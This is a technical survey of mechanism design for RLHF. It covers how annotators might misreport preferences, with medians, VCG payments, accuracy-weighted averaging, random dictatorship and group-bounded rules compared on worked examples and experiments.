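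Suppose 60% of a population have a weight of −0.1 on some feature and 40% have a weight of +1. The mean weight is 0.34, so the best policy raises the feature to its upper limit. But the median weight is −0.1, so the algorithm's policy pushes the feature to its lower limit, and recruiting more annotators doesn't change this. If the feature ranges from −1 to 1, the best policy gives an average utility of 0.34 and the algorithm's policy gives −0.34.

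The proof wrongly assumes that the chance of an annotator being some distance from the mean is well below one half. That is true of large distances, but here 60% of the population are 0.44 below the mean. Kleine Buening and colleagues still claim convergence to the optimal policy in the abstract of their NeurIPS 2025 version, and mention only coverage as a condition. The lemma would hold if the population were symmetric. In a box, the policy is right if the population's mean and median have the same sign on every feature.

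More data makes the outcome worse in this example. While the confidence sets of the 60% include zero, the algorithm cannot rule out a positive median, so it leaves the feature at 0. Once those sets shrink enough to exclude zero, it lowers the feature to −1. The 60% can make this happen sooner by exaggerating. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that exaggeration cannot reduce welfare because it only prevents mistaken signs, but in this example a mistaken sign would have raised welfare.

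The students who need to hear about the Pell Grant are in the same position as the 40%, and the median gives them no way to express how much it matters to them. Under the Borda count, they could at least try to express this by misreporting their preferences.

No exactly strategyproof rule solves this problem, even in a box. If one annotator wants more of a feature and another wants less, a strategyproof rule cannot respond to how strongly either of them feels. Raising the feature reduces welfare whenever the second annotator has more at stake, and lowering it reduces welfare whenever the first does. The highest total utility the rule can guarantee is 0, which it achieves by leaving the feature at 0. The box gives annotators a reason to be honest, but good welfare depends on a further assumption about how their preferences are distributed.

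### Lessons from regression

Work on strategyproof regression is more encouraging about using medians with many features. Huang and colleagues credit Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia with showing in 2010 that minimizing the sum of absolute errors is strategyproof when each person has publicly known features and reports one private value. Unlike with least squares, a report far from the fit pulls on it no harder than a close one, so exaggerating achieves nothing, just as with a median.

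Chen, Podimata and colleagues extended the method to weighted errors in 2018, and asked how much accuracy a strategyproof method must lose. The best known guarantee was that the total squared error would be at most n times the least-squares minimum, where n is the number of people. Huang and colleagues have now reduced that factor to d + 1, where d is the number of coefficients in the model. For 1,000 people and 10 coefficients, it falls from 1,000 to 11. They also proved that no deterministic strategyproof rule, or lottery over such rules, can guarantee a smaller factor.

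Huang and colleagues proposed weighting each person's absolute error by the square root of her leverage, which measures how strongly the model can move its prediction for her. ChatGPT derived the guarantee, which bounds the rule's squared error. The proof splits that error into two parts. One part is the same for any choice of coefficients and is at most the least-squares minimum. The other part depends on the coefficients, and the weighting keeps it to at most d times that minimum.

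The approximation factor depends on dimension because the predictions of a model with d coefficients can vary in only d independent directions. The leverages add up to d, so each person's average leverage falls as more people take part. If the model is a single constant, d is 1 and the rule reduces to the ordinary median, which has a factor of 2.

Randomized rules can do better if honesty only has to be each person's best strategy on average. One of Huang and colleagues' rules randomly picks about half as many people as there are coefficients, fits their reports exactly, and uses least squares for everyone else. The people it picks already have perfect predictions, and the others have too little influence to gain on average by misreporting. This brings the factor below 2 for any number of coefficients if people care about their absolute error. If they care about their squared error, the best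 possible factor is again d + 1.

These guarantees don't carry over to RLHF, because a person in the regression setting cares only about the prediction for her, whereas an annotator cares about everything the policy does. The two fields also measure success differently. In the 60%/40% example, the median's squared error is 1.67 times the mean's, which is within the factor of 2, but the policy still moves the feature in the wrong direction.

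## Payments, accuracy weights and lotteries

A median ignores how strongly annotators feel, which stops them from exaggerating. Developers who can charge annotators money can still use that information, because an annotator who exaggerates may have to pay for it.

### Charging people for their effect on others

The standard method is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which economists developed in the 1960s and 1970s. It chooses the outcome with the highest total reported utility and charges each person the amount by which her participation lowers everyone else's total.

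The earlier attack on Pessimistic Social Welfare shows why honesty is then in an annotator's interest. Response a gives each of two annotators a utility of 1/2, while response b gives 3/4 to annotator 1 and nothing to annotator 2. Without annotator 1, the algorithm would have chosen a for annotator 2.

| Annotator 1's report | Response chosen | Her utility | Loss to annotator 2, which she pays | What she is left with |
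|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | a | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| False | b | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

If she really cared three times as much, a would be worth 3/2 to her and b 9/4. An honest report would then get her b, which has the higher total, and she would gain 3/4 for a charge of 1/2. In general, her payoff is her own true utility plus the others' reported utility, minus an amount she cannot influence. She therefore wants the highest total, and an honest report makes the algorithm maximize that total. The factor-of-k theorem does not apply here, because once outcomes have prices, an annotator with more at stake may choose a different outcome.

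In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) apply this to annotators who report probabilities. In their example, one annotator gives the first of two answers 60% and the others all give it 20%. The rule takes the lowest support anyone gives each answer, here 20% and 40%, and rescales these to add up to 1, so the first answer gets a third. If the first annotator instead reports 87% (13/15), the first answer gets exactly the 60% she believes it should. Park and colleagues prove that honesty is each annotator's best strategy if the rule minimises the total distance between the result and everyone's reported opinions, and each annotator pays for the distance her report adds for the others.

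Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider groups that share the cost of one model, such as departments of a company or hospitals in a city. Each group reports a reward model and its size. Without charges, a group that sees some value in every response, but prefers some to others, can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite. Sun and colleagues extend VCG to training that penalises drift from the original model. They also show that, for common penalties, the only other charges that make truthful reporting optimal are the same ones plus an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report.

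They tested this on Llama-2 7B, a small language model from Meta, with two simulated groups, one wanting harmless answers and the other funny ones. A group that exaggerated its size or its disagreement with the other group got a model it liked better, but once the charges were counted, it did best by being honest. The gain from exaggerating is the more informative result, because the theory already guarantees that honesty is best when the provider picks the best model from a fixed list, as it did here.

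Payments are harder to calculate in real training, because the provider has to train another model without each group to work out what that group owes. Ten groups require ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest comparing against checkpoints saved during the main run, which weakens the guarantee, or stopping the extra runs early, which can leave the provider owing money to a group.

VCG also requires finding the best outcome exactly. If training falls short, a false report might lead to a better model. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, avoid this problem in an auction where advertisers pay to influence a chatbot's replies. Their system samples candidate replies and picks one at random, favouring replies that the advertisers value and the original model would plausibly give. It uses a different payment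 formula, due to Jean-Charles Rochet, which keeps honesty optimal even when the sample is too small to contain the best reply.

### Whether annotators would pay

Few annotators would accept being charged for their opinions, since they expect to earn money, whereas advertisers and corporate customers already expect to pay. Park and colleagues reply that a government could impose the charges as a tax, or that AI companies could use negative payments. A company could also deduct the charges from a fixed wage without changing the incentives. Hao and Duan consider per-query payments too costly to administer when people answer on their phones.

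A developer would also have to ask annotators how much money an outcome is worth to them, because comparisons show only how consistently they prefer one response to another. Their answers would partly reflect their wealth. In the Pell Grant example, well-off students could afford to pay more to keep the information out than poorer students could pay to have it included.

Payments can also encourage annotators to work carefully. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, model annotators who choose both how much effort to make and whether to answer truthfully. They propose a framework called Acyclic Peer Agreement and hope to prove that it rewards effort and honesty. This addresses crowdworkers who click at random to save time, but someone who cares about the model's behaviour might give up part of a fee to change it.

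### Giving accurate annotators more influence

Hao and Duan reward annotators with influence instead of money. They proposed their scheme in 2024 and extended it in May 2026. In each round, annotators report how likely it is that one of two answers is correct, for example whether a road is congested. The platform averages the reports using a weight for each annotator. When it later learns the truth, it multiplies each weight by

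1 − α · (average squared error of the annotator's reports)

where α is a small constant. All weights shrink, but those of accurate annotators shrink more slowly.

An annotator who wants as much weight as possible does best to report what she believes. If she thinks an answer is 60% likely to be correct, reporting 60% gives an expected squared error of 0.24, while reporting 80% gives 0.28. Other ways of rewarding accuracy can encourage lying. Hao and Duan give the example of a rule that awards a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, the same annotator expects a weight of 0.3 if she reports 60% and 0.6 if she reports 80%. Even Hedge, a standard learning algorithm that shrinks weights exponentially with squared error, gives her a reason to exaggerate.

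Performance is measured by regret, the platform's total squared error minus that of the single most accurate annotator. With N annotators and T rounds, the mechanism's regret is at most 3√(T · ln N / 2). For 50 annotators, this bound is about 0.04 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.004 after a million. The median's regret can grow in proportion to T. For example, if one annotator is always right and two others always say 50%, the median is always 50%, and the platform's squared error is 0.25 in every round.

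The scheme needs a truth that someone can check, though occasional mistakes in checking do little harm. For traffic, Hao and Duan point to the nearly 40,000 detectors under California's roads, but they acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing has nothing similar. No measurement can determine whether a chatbot should be blunt or tactful, so in Coyne's terms the scheme suits annotators who supply evidence, not those who represent the public.

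It also assumes that annotators want influence for its own sake. An annotator who wants the model to give a particular answer could build up weight by reporting honestly on other questions, then use that weight to support a false report on the question they care about.

### A model's effect on welfare as one vector

In August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues published an approach that needs neither money nor a checkable truth. They consider a model that chooses between two given options in each query. As in the work of Kleine Buening and colleagues, people's utilities are weighted sums of features. If x is the difference in features between the first option and the second, and p is the probability that the model chooses the first, the model's impact is

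ψ = average over queries of (p − 1/2) · x

The dot product of a person's weights and ψ is her average gain compared with tossing a coin on every query. Suppose there are two equally common queries, with feature differences (1, 0) and (0, 2). A model that chooses the first option 90% of the time on the first query and 50% of the time on the second has impact ψ = (0.2, 0). Someone with weights (3, −1) gains 0.6 from it. Two models with the same impact are equally good for everyone, even if they answer individual queries differently.

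This makes it easier to find strategyproof rules. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that developers can settle each query by a separate vote, as long as extra support never makes an option less likely to win and a unanimous choice always wins. Honesty is optimal for the same reason as in the median algorithm's separate votes on features.

This holds only when there are two options. With three, someone whose favourite has no chance can gain by voting for her second choice, as supporters of small parties often do. A chatbot that writes its own reply has far more than two options, so the voting result fits much better with systems that make either-or decisions, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney.

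Random dictatorship is one of these voting rules. If three of five people prefer option A, the model chooses A 60% of the time. Developers could implement it by training a model for each person and picking one at random for each query. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give each person the same expected utility as this lottery, although in some cases it can only come arbitrarily close. For example, if everyone agrees on every query, the model should always choose the option they prefer, but Bradley–Terry probabilities must be below 1.

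A lottery also gives extreme views influence in proportion to the number of annotators who hold them. If 2% of annotators prefer an insulting reply to a polite one, the model will choose the insult 2% of the time. A majority vote on each query avoids this and is just as strategyproof.

### When ordinary RLHF is strategyproof

Wojtowicz and colleagues find that pooled RLHF is strategyproof when annotators answer without noise. Noise explains why this differs from the 2025 finding that annotators can manipulate pooled RLHF. At the best fit, the reward model's predicted choices match the annotators' choices on average for each feature. The trained model therefore has the same impact as one that answers each query by picking an annotator at random and copying her answer.

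If honest annotators always choose the option they prefer, RLHF amounts to a vote on each query, and an annotator can lie only by choosing the option she likes less, which can only hurt her. But under the Bradley–Terry model, honest answers are noisy. An annotator who honestly picks A 60% of the time likes it slightly better, and she can gain by picking it every time. With ten annotators who answer equally often, this has the same effect as raising the model's chance of choosing A by four percentage points. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume noisy answers, so both findings are correct.

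If everyone exaggerates in this way, the result is a random dictatorship, and information about how much people care is lost. Suppose one annotator prefers A by 4 units of utility and two others prefer B by 0.5 each, so A gives the higher total utility. When they answer honestly but with some noise, the model chooses A about 58% of the time. If all three always pick their favourite, this falls to 33%.

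The result also requires the training queries to match those the model will receive in use. If they don't, an annotator may gain by answering falsely on a query that is common in training but rare in use, because her answer also changes how the model responds to other queries with the same features.

### What a random dictatorship costs

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can lose essentially all of the achievable welfare when a few people feel strongly and most people mildly prefer the opposite. In the skewed population where the median failed, a random dictatorship gives an average utility of about −0.07, better than the median's −0.34 but far below the best possible 0.34.

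They then calculated the loss on four datasets of real choices. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people preferring each option, so a margin of 0.60 corresponds to an 80–20 split.

| Dataset | What people chose between | Welfare lost | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney Allocation | Patients who need a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Community Alignment | Language-model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 |
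| 412 Food Rescue | Recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Moral Machine | Groups of characters in trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

Community Alignment is the dataset closest to RLHF. It had 2,387 annotators after Wojtowicz and colleagues removed those with fewer than 20 answers. For a group this large, the factor-of-k theorem would allow a guarantee of only 0.04% of the best achievable welfare, but the random dictatorship kept 74% of the possible gain over coin tosses. People in these datasets disagree, but rarely in the lopsided way that causes the worst losses.

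These results are calculated from estimated preferences, without training or deploying a language model. The estimates correctly predicted about 88% of held-out choices for kidneys but only 60% for the Moral Machine. Errors in the estimates can look like disagreement, so the 41.8% may overstate the true loss. Averages also hide the people who do badly. In Community Alignment, the random dictatorship left some annotators worse off than coin tosses would have, but so did ordinary RLHF and the policy with the highest total welfare.

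### Limiting groups instead of individuals

Kim and colleagues set a weaker goal, population-bounded manipulability. People may still gain by lying, but there is a limit on how far all the people with the same favourite response can push it beyond their share of the population.

A random dictatorship would hold each group to exactly its share. But pooled comparisons don't reveal those shares if the model chooses among three or more responses. Suppose half of the annotators rank three responses A > B > C and half rank them C > B > A. Every pair is tied, as it would be if half ranked them B > A > C and half C > A > B. Yet A is the favourite of half the annotators in the first case and of nobody in the second. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid this problem because their model never chooses between more than two options at once.

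Kim and colleagues use the comparisons to set an upper limit on each group's share. Everyone whose favourite is A votes for A whenever it is compared with another response, so their share of the population cannot exceed A's lowest vote share in those comparisons. The algorithm chooses each response with a probability proportional to its lowest vote share. In both cases above, every response's lowest vote share is 50%, so each has a one-third chance of being chosen.

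They prove that a group with a share w of the population cannot push its favourite above a probability of (w + 1)/2. For a 10% group the limit is 55%, which sounds like weak protection. But their proof also gives a tighter limit,

u / (u + 1 − w)

where u is the favourite's worst result when everyone is honest. If a 10% group's favourite gets only 10% of the votes in its worst comparison, the group cannot push it above 10%. If it gets 30%, the limit is 25%. The limit comes close to one half only for a response that nearly everyone else also ranks highly, and such a response may be a good compromise.

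Kim and colleagues measured manipulation using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. When one group misreported, the probability of its favourite rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF. Under a version of their algorithm that slightly favours majority winners, it rose by less than 0.1 points.

Their language-model experiment instead measured how often people would prefer a fine-tuned model's answers to the original's, and how much of its proportional share the worst-served group received. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, and compared the result with a model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that uses comparisons without a separate reward model.

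| Task | Win rate, Kim and colleagues | Win rate, DPO | Worst-served group's portion of its share, Kim and colleagues | Worst-served group's portion of its share, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colours | 62% | 86% | 9% | 0% |
| Level of expertise | 76% | 77% | 14% | 13% |
| Writing style | 84% | 85% | 50% | 38% |

The colour task used 1,000 simulated people, and GPT-4.1 made the comparisons in the other two tasks. Proportionality improved in all three, but win rate fell substantially in the colour task and slightly in the others. Kim and colleagues did not have any group misreport in this experiment, so their evidence that the algorithm resists manipulation in practice comes only from the film experiment.
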